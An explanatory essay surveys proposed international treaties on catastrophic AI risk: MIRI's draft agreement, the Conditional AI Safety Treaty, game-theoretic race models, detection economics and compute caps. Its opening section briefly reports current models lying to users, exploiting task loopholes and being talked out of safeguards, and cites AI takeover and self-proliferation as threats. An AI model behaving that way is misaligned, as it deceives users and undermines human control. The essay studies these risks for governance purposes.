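# Minimal and Strong Institutions for an International Treaty on Catastrophic AI Risk

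## What the treaty must prevent and the range of institutions proposed

An international treaty on catastrophic AI risk would be a legal agreement among states to keep artificial intelligence from causing mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or comparable harm across borders. It would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No binding treaty of this kind is in force as of December 2026. Researchers, campaigners and at least one AI company have proposed designs that differ enormously in how much authority states would hand over, ranging from a shared rule and a hotline between two governments to something close to world government.

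### The harms at issue

Fear of losing control of AI drives the strictest proposals. An automated training process shapes a modern AI system's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can read the system's goals from the weights or edit goals into them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that a system could become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently while pursuing aims its makers never chose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome. As evidence, they cite that users can talk current models out of their safeguards, and that these models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

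That evidence shows that developers lack firm control over today's systems. It doesn't settle whether a stronger system would act against its developers, and experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are personal judgements, since there are no past cases to base them on. The MIRI team answers that 10% already far exceeds the risks that states tolerate from the nuclear industry, so a government need not share MIRI's more pessimistic view to want a treaty.

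Mass-casualty misuse requires only a capable model and a person with bad intent. The usual examples are new biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Defenders can use AI too, but Scher and colleagues expect attackers to have an advantage until defenders harden the targeted systems, and they think some weapons may be cheaper to use than to stop. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that an intruder who steals a model's weights can remove its safety filters. Poor security at a laboratory in one country can therefore give attackers anywhere a model without those filters.

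War is the remaining danger, and it could come before any superintelligence exists. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), a work-in-progress research note, describes how AI systems might take over AI research and speed up their own improvement, giving the project running them enough of a lead to disarm every other military. Rivals who see this coming have reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres. The note acknowledges that nobody knows whether progress would be that fast or that concentrated, but this may hardly matter for the risk of war, since fear of such a lead could be enough to make governments act.

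### Why one state's caution does not protect it

A state that forbids dangerous projects at home is still exposed to those abroad. Scher and colleagues roughly estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

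Better algorithms also make AI easier for everyone else to build. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²² in a little over six. Unless research slows as well, the number of groups that could build such a system will keep growing while the cautious states wait.

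The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank in Washington, starts from the same rivalry and opposes a global regulator, which it calls "unwise and unlikely to work". It argues that many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries advance. The US president still opposed global regulation in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

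Much of this disagreement depends on what governments believe they are racing towards. Holding back looks like surrender if superintelligence is a weapon its builder can control, but if it would destroy its builder too, every state gains from a halt, provided it can verify that the others have halted. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

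### What it means to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement by which states accept duties under international law. A government usually signs first and ratifies later, once its domestic procedure allows. After ratifying, the state is a party, and the duties also bind its future governments. A state that stays out is a non-party and owes the others nothing under the treaty. Declarations and codes of conduct, known as soft law, create expectations without legal duties. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does.

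All of this is hard to enforce because states are sovereign, which means no outside authority may command them without their consent. A national regulator can fine a company and call the police, but no international body has comparable power over governments. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China, which have the most important AI projects, can each veto its decisions. In practice, parties enforce treaties on one another through pressure, sanctions or the threat to withdraw.

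The nuclear record shows both the achievements and the limits of treaties that rely on consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviews the cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was of unlimited duration, yet the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian breaches, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it.

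The world has lived with those failures, but the draft treaty is based on the view that the world could not live with even one superintelligence built by an outsider. It therefore restricts withdrawal about as far as a treaty based on consent can. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time. After leaving, it can still face protective actions, the measures from sanctions to force that the treaty allows against a project judged to threaten catastrophe. A state determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to surrender or disable its clusters before leaving.

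A treaty can also put softer pressure on states, such as trade restrictions. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Steven Hoffman and others finding that trade and finance treaties, and treaties with some means of enforcement, have a better record than others. They also review a proposal by Robert Trager and others that builds on this finding. An international body would certify each state's AI oversight, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

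### Seven models from 2023

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function. A body for scientific consensus would do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, although that panel built on almost two decades of international assessments and AI has no such base. Forums for political consensus, like the G7, set norms but risk agreeing only on the weak ones that every member will accept. Bodies that coordinate policy, like the International Civil Aviation Organization, align national rules; Trager's certification scheme is of this type. Other bodies would provide early warning and emergency response, though a response to a dangerous system already at large may come too late. Joint research projects are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Schemes to distribute AI's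 benefits might win over poorer states but might also spread dangerous technology.

The remaining model, enforcement of standards or restrictions, attracted a particularly large share of the proposals, many of them for some form of "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and critics doubted the analogy on technical and political grounds. The most telling objection is that the IAEA took forty years to develop, and an agency for frontier AI is unlikely to have that long. States founded the IAEA in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took its leading role against proliferation with the treaty of 1968 and gained much stronger inspection powers only in 1997.

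Sorting institutions by function does not show how much sovereignty states give up. With inspection, they give up little if each government inspects its own firms, but a great deal if foreign officials inspect military data centres.

### A ladder of designs

Arranged by the powers that pass from states to a shared body, the proposals form a ladder.

With a hotline and shared guardrails, governments promise each other certain conduct and share certain information, but transfer no power. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, from May 2026, begins the path to adoption with such measures. The first is a joint promise not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. The US and China have taken first steps in this direction. ABC News reported a planned channel for AI incidents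 in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and AsiaOne reported an understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A network of national safety institutes lets states share technical judgement. Scholefield and colleagues propose that these government testing bodies jointly set a compute threshold and audit the models above it. Governments would agree in advance to pause any project in which the institutes find an unacceptable risk, and each would enforce the pause through its own police and courts. Hotlines and networks are both minimal designs, in which states share a risk limit (the line that no party may cross), information and a dispute procedure, but make and enforce decisions nationally.

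OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* called in 2023 for an inspection agency with authority to "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment (quoted in Maas and Villalobos). OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Models below a significant capability threshold would need no licence or audit.

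In an agency design, the treaty body has its own inspectors and a council whose decisions bind its members. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website is an example. Its council decides by majority vote, and an outvoted government must still comply. Five of the fifteen seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. The council can order an inspection over a government's objection or require a violator to give up AI hardware. The states keep control of armed force.

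Under pooled control, states also give up the right to build advanced AI themselves. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose global limits on compute and a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single institution where scientists from all signatory countries would work on advanced AI safety. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only the consortium could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The idea comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities.

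The strongest institution in the range is a world government, a general authority above states that makes law, judges cases and commands force on more than one subject. Proposals for AI rarely ask for one. The closest in Maas and Villalobos's review comes from Alexey Turchin and others, whose UN-backed control agency would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". It doesn't fully meet the definition because containing AI would be its only subject. Forethought describes how a world government could also arise without a treaty, if the first project to reach human-level AI outgrew every government, including the one that launched it.

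### The MIRI draft agreement

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published their draft treaty in November 2025. They aim to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they expect could take decades, while people keep using today's AI. They also presented the main paper, without the draft articles, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The treaty's fifteen articles divide the work as follows.

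| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| I | Parties neither build superintelligence nor permit it, and assist or at least do not impede reasonable measures against outsiders' projects |
| II | Definitions and compute thresholds |
| III | An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body |
| IV | Bans, reporting and approval for training runs |
| V | Large chip clusters move to declared, monitored sites |
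| VI | Monitoring of chip production and sales |
| VII | Checks on what the monitored chips compute |
| VIII | Limits on research that advances general AI or weakens verification |
| IX | National agencies, interviews and auditors to police those limits |
| X | Shared intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) |
| XI | Dispute procedure, with five days to answer a concern |
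| XII | Protective actions, up to cyber and military operations |
| XIII | Secure testing of new models |
| XIV | Amendments, and a review conference every three years |
| XV | Withdrawal on twelve months' notice |

Training below 10²² FLOP is unrestricted. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and the parties ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. The ban would have covered leading systems of 2025 such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

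A limit on hardware backs up the limit on training. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A cluster that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a secret run of 10²⁴ would take roughly two years. The drafters call all these numbers guesses. They also admit that the plan forgoes useful AI, gives up the American lead and creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

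The technical report and the version on the book's website share these thresholds and most of their wording, but differ in who makes decisions. The website version creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with an annual conference in which every party has a vote and a fifteen-seat council that approves challenge inspections by majority. In the technical report, the council at first consists only of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either country can block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the two countries run independent verification with their own intelligence services, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for any training run in the monitored band. In the website version, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can ask for more time.

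A treaty can set strict limits without giving its institutions much power. The same severe limit can be combined with a council that decides by majority vote or with an arrangement in which two parties each hold a veto.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, and the independent researcher Samuel Martin published a proposal in March 2025. Under their proposal, developers that exceed a compute threshold must pass audits of the model, its protection against theft, and the company's safety management. The safety institutes set and revise the threshold and may add other measures. Public institutes run the sensitive model tests at intervals during development, with access to the system's inner workings, while accredited private firms may handle the rest. Cloud providers must identify their customers and report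 how much compute they use.

The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and it could not work without the United States and China. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but each state is ultimately responsible for enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption that several other plans give to a joint international laboratory.

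Development continues only if the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, so the proposal depends on their ability to evaluate models. The authors acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and they quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also note that China had no official national institute, only five bodies that together covered similar functions. Among sensitive models, each institute could probably test only those developed in its own country, so the United States would have to trust China's findings about Chinese systems, and vice versa.

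Scher and colleagues at MIRI raise a more fundamental objection. They would also prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and that a halt must come before a dangerous model exists. If they are right, an audit during training may find the danger too late. But if tests improve quickly enough, the conditional treaty would prevent the same harms while stopping far less AI development.

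## Deciding which powers states need to share

States give up some sovereignty with every power they hand to a shared body, and negotiators get one more thing to disagree about. A drafter can test each transfer by asking whether states would fail at the task if they acted separately. If each government can do the job at home and the others can rely on the result, the treaty should leave the job to national governments.

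States need a common limit on AI because one state's caution doesn't protect it from AI built elsewhere. Two governments can negotiate that limit without creating an international body to set it. A standing body becomes useful if the limit has to change faster than diplomats can renegotiate it, as a compute threshold might while algorithms keep improving.

The case for sharing is strongest for the power to check compliance, because a government can inspect its own laboratories thoroughly and still give its rival no reason to believe the results. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) raises this problem about a proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would help within each laboratory but not between rival states. Satellites and spies can supply some of the missing evidence, but each state has to let outsiders in to supply the rest.

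States need to share decisions about particular projects only when those decisions require judgement. National officials can apply a FLOP limit themselves, because a training run either exceeds it or doesn't. But if the rule is that a model must pose no unacceptable risk, each government will be tempted to be lenient with its own companies, and other governments will want to take part in the decision.

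Any state can already punish a violation by imposing sanctions or resuming its own AI programme, without asking permission. Acting separately fails when other countries keep trading with the violator, or when each waits for someone else to bear the cost. Parties can fix much of this by agreeing in advance what each of them will do. Disputes over facts are harder to leave to the parties, because an accused state can't credibly clear itself and its accuser may be mistaken or lying. A separate body has to establish what happened, whether or not its rulings are binding.

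How much punishment a treaty needs depends on whether states would still want to cheat once they were sure that the others were complying.

### Two games

Game theorists distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as the other also restrains itself. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used both models to analyse rivalry between armed states.

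*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses both games to describe the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Each cell in the tables below lists state A's payoff first and state B's second. Only the ranking of each state's payoffs matters.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
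| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Assurance game:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that perfect inspectors assure A that B is complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining, so the treaty must also impose a penalty that outweighs the extra point. In the assurance game, A gets 5 by restraining and only 3 by racing, so verification is enough. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, also concludes that, strictly speaking, a treaty needs no enforcement in an assurance game, though giving each side enough assurance remains hard.

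The worse a state fares if it restrains alone, the more assurance it needs. With the payoffs in the second table, A should restrain if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to restrain. If restraining alone meant subjugation, worth −8 instead of 0, A would need to be 82% sure that B would restrain. This would still be an assurance game, but the states would need far better inspection. Mutual racing is also stable in this game, so two frightened governments can end up racing even though neither wants that outcome.

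### Which game governments are in

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two equal countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. At equal speed, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that keeps to the baseline pace when its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

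Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c from the shared danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10 and an assurance game when c is 30.

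The 2026 post makes a similar calculation using the probability of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at a 10% chance of doom. On these models, the disagreement is mostly about how much danger governments think there is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is large enough. They begin with the racers' own assumptions that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate everyone else. They then change the payoffs in the first table in steps. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race increases several risks, including AI takeover, misuse by the winner, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. Making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only the first. Safety tests also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer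 from stopping when a test goes badly.

Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as joint restraint, because domination may require a very large lead and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing model weights or sabotaging data centres. Finally they raise joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers and might build trust. This produces the assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that the race is a trust dilemma because the military advantage that makes superintelligence attractive also makes racing for it likely to start a war.

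The last step in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is the weakest. The higher payoff for joint restraint depends on cooperation working, which they say depends partly on verification and enforcement. A good treaty might create an assurance game, but a drafter can't assume that game already exists when deciding whether the treaty needs penalties.

Those who favour racing reply that if a state's rival races anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the state does, and racing at least lowers its chance of being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They deny that any rival is certain to, and argue that racing by one side encourages the other to race. Supporters of racing also say that a slowdown would hold back safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants.

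*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the racing view as a formula. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula omits catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat while misaligned AI is a prospective one. This assumes, without proving, that misaligned AI is the less pressing danger, but it may describe how governments think.

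American advocates of racing often do talk this way. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument in September 2026, as *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported in China's state-run *Global Times*. In the same newspaper, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) relayed a Chinese expert's answer that no winner can escape the risks.

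The two sides may even have different incentives. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they compare how bad losing control would be with how good winning safely would be. If the winner gets everything and the stronger side usually wins, their formulas imply that equal rivals will race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. When one state is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard still races in the hope of overtaking it. A treaty between such states would need penalties mainly to keep the laggard from racing.

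### When cheating pays

Since nobody can be sure which game applies, a drafter should plan for the harder case, in which states want to cheat. Suppose that a successful cheat gains G, while one who is caught forfeits that gain and pays a penalty S. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pS on average. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

p > G / (G + S).

With G = 100 and S = 400, inspectors need to catch just over 20% of cheats, but with S = 50 they need to catch 67%. Heavy penalties therefore look like a cheap substitute for inspectors.

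Penalties cannot substitute for detection if a cheating state can finish building superintelligence first. A state that had built it and kept control of it might be too strong for anyone to sanction or attack, and if the state had lost control, punishing it would achieve nothing. In either case, the state would not bear the penalty S. p must therefore be the probability of detecting a secret project while other states can still respond. If inspectors eventually find 90% of secret projects but only 10% in time, then p is 10%, and deterring a state that would gain 100 from cheating requires a penalty above 900. If inspectors find none in time, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

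States cannot rely on punishing a cheat in later rounds, which is the usual remedy when rivals deal with each other repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once and that no later rounds follow it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time there might be. Gan models a pause agreed by a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the worked example, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. The only penalty for cheating is that the agreement ends if the other country detects it in time, restarts its own programme and returns both to the race. In the formula, G is therefore 0.7 and S is 1.5, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%.

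A secret programme begun in the follower country at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the same programme would need 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began after two years. An inspectorate that takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore catch the first programme in time, but not one begun a year or more into the pause.

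Keeping timely detection at 32% therefore takes more and more inspection. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the inspection costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months. A two-month delay between discovery and response cuts it to 10.9 months, which is a good reason not to give the decision to a slow committee. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the original inspection cost.

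Gan chose these values for illustration and assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, because it requires only that compute keeps growing while capabilities stay the same.

Even when a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That success rate could be acceptable in a trade agreement, but it is too high for a treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophe. Reducing it to 5% would take about eight times as much inspection, several times what either country in the example would pay for.

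The threat to restart also becomes less credible as racing becomes more dangerous. When Gan assumes that a race has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. This is the best argument for preparing joint penalties other than ending the treaty, such as sanctions or, in extreme cases, force.

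The danger itself can also deter cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share the risk of a disaster, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, the firms race even if they can see each other's progress. In a middle range, restraint can last only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough. When the risk is high, restraint can last however long discovery takes, because a firm that pushes ahead endangers itself. This deterrent offers little protection if the government most inclined to cheat doesn't believe in the danger.

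*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that early detection through verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which reduces G as well as raising p. Wagman proposes that governments act even earlier by agreeing on warning signs that trigger a slowdown before a dangerous capability exists. Her examples include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself and unusual increases in compute use.

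### A shared goal or detailed rules

All of this assumes that the rules are precise enough to tell when a state has broken them. The policy researcher David Manheim argued in 2026 that states can begin negotiating before they work out such rules, as long as they share a clear goal.

Manheim's example of failure is the pandemic treaty, which governments proposed in 2021 after COVID-19 arrived. They never agreed on its purpose. Some wanted fair access to vaccines, while others cared about supply chains or stronger health systems. He thinks the resulting text contains hardly any real commitments and leaves each country in charge of its own health policy.

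Governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and they pursued that goal piece by piece. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963, adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and limited strategic weapons in agreements from 1972 to 2010. For AI, Manheim proposes the goal that nobody builds superintelligence until it is known to be safe. The parties would update the rules whenever someone found a way around them.

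Nuclear history also provides the best argument against Manheim. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Soviet counterproposal both aimed to eliminate atomic weapons, but the United States wanted international control in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. They did not agree, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later. Manheim cites this dispute to show that imposing a complete scheme at the start rarely works. It is equally good evidence that two governments can share a goal and still fail to agree, because the order of the steps determines which of them is exposed in the meantime.

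Governments that agree on a goal for AI could have a similar hidden disagreement. Two governments might both promise not to build superintelligence until it is safe, while one expects its own scientists to decide when it is safe and the other expects a joint body to decide. They would not discover this difference until someone wanted to build it.

Parties can correct some details after signing, such as a badly chosen compute threshold. But they must first settle the details that determine whether a cheat could finish before the others could react, such as who may enter a data centre, with how much notice, and how soon the others may respond. Even in an assurance game, where each government prefers to hold back if the others do, a government has little reason to do so if it doesn't know whether it would have time to react.

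## Agreeing on the risk limit

Governments can't check whether others are complying with a treaty until they agree on what would count as a breach. The treaty could state the risk limit as a maximum probability of catastrophe, a list of things that no AI may be able to do, or a cap on the compute used in training. A maximum probability is closest to what governments want to control, but compute is the easiest of the three for inspectors to measure. Most drafts use a compute cap, which governments would have to lower as algorithms improve.

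### A maximum probability of catastrophe

Nuclear regulators already use numerical risk targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. The Existential Risk Observatory cites this goal in its summary of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which national safety institutes could require developers to keep risk below a stated level. The developer would measure the risk and submit a safety case, a structured argument in which it identifies the hazards, explains how each could lead to harm, and gives evidence that the remaining risk is below that level. The institute would then accept or reject the safety case.

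Even if every project stays within its risk limit, the risk to the world grows with the number of projects. Suppose that 20 frontier projects run for ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. With 100 projects, it is nearly 10%. To keep the world's risk below 1 in 1,000 for the decade, each of the 20 projects would have to stay below about 1 in 200,000 per year, and that limit would have to tighten whenever another project started. Governments would soon be bargaining over how to divide the permitted risk among their projects.

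The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. If they tended to fail together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be lower. A mistake shared by all the estimates could change the result more. If every project were ten times as dangerous as estimated in its safety case, the 2% would become 18%.

Reactor engineers can attempt such estimates because they have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and operators fail. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that the estimates assume plants always follow the safety rules, despite more than a thousand reported violations a year. They also assume that pressure vessels cannot fail, although brittle metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. In one document, the NRC tells its staff to use the safety goals when writing regulations, not when deciding on a particular licence.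 But those enforcing an AI treaty would need its risk limit to decide whether a particular project may continue.

AI developers have no comparable failure records. Twenty projects would have to run for 1,500 years without a catastrophe before their record alone gave 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 per project per year. Until then, estimates would have to rely on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance that AI turns out catastrophically at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put it at 10% to 25%. Nobody can derive a yearly figure for one project from guesses like these. A government accused of exceeding the limit could sincerely defend every assumption in its safety case while its accuser just as sincerely rejected them all.

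Scholefield and colleagues report that Marie Buhl and others suggested early safety cases could simply show that a model lacks some dangerous ability, and that mathematical proofs of safety might come later. So for now, a limit stated as a probability would mostly work as a limit on capabilities.

### A list of forbidden capabilities

A treaty could name the dangerous abilities directly. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list that includes cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). The protocol on blinding lasers is a partial precedent, because it bans weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues note that such wording doesn't prevent anyone from making the banned thing by accident. This is a real possibility with AI, because abilities emerge during training without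 anybody designing them.

Testers at the company or a safety institute would run the tests, and their results depend partly on how hard they try. Rewording a prompt can change a score considerably, and some developers claim to get better performance from their own models than outsiders can. New prompting methods may also improve an old model's performance, so a model could pass the test one year and exceed the limit the next without further training.

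The meaning of a score may also be unclear. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. Righetti would prefer experiments that could convince a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their systems are safe, as other high-risk industries must, but concede that developers can't yet show how a system reaches its conclusions.

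Because the evidence is so weak, the burden of proof would decide most disputes. A government could defend almost any model if its accusers had to prove danger, while requiring developers to prove safety would leave few frontier models legal.

Timing is a more serious problem than accuracy, because testers can't test a model until it has been trained. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A state that had trained a forbidden model could delete it and still be unable to prove that no copy survived. Barnett would also forbid models that are harmless in themselves but could speed up AI research or become dangerous after modification, which testers would find even harder to identify.

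MIRI's draft treaty ultimately aims to prevent a capability, superintelligence, without requiring anyone to measure it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no one could test safely. Under the draft, any unauthorised training beyond the compute limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accused government can't defend itself by arguing that its model would have been harmless.

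### A cap on training compute

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's operations per second and by the length of the run in seconds. A developer can calculate it before starting, and an inspector with access to the chips can check it. Scher and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 achieves half its peak speed at low precision, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days.

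According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the main reason for limiting compute is that the parties can apply the limit before a dangerous model exists. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules in three jurisdictions all rely on what developers report, with no independent technical means of verifying it.

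The table compares recent models with the training limits in MIRI's draft. The figure for the largest runs comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What falls there | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Runs that sixteen H100s finish within about a week | Unrestricted |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Runs costing up to about $1 million | Approval and monitoring |
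| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | Banned |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | Banned |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | Banned |
| Above 10²⁵ | About 30 models by 2025, the first being GPT-4 | Banned |
| Above 10²⁶ | The largest runs so far | Banned |

The ban applies to new training. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and people could keep using them and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The cap is still severe, at one-hundredth of the largest runs. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

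MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take, and calls its own number a gamble. Other drafters have made very different guesses. The bans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) begin at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. A commenter on a forum copy of the MIRI post thought that even 10²⁰ might be enough, which is about 27 hours' work for one H100, and advised designing the treaty around what governments can enforce. But if 10²⁰ is enough, no enforceable cap would prevent superintelligence, and the treaty would have to rely on controlling research.

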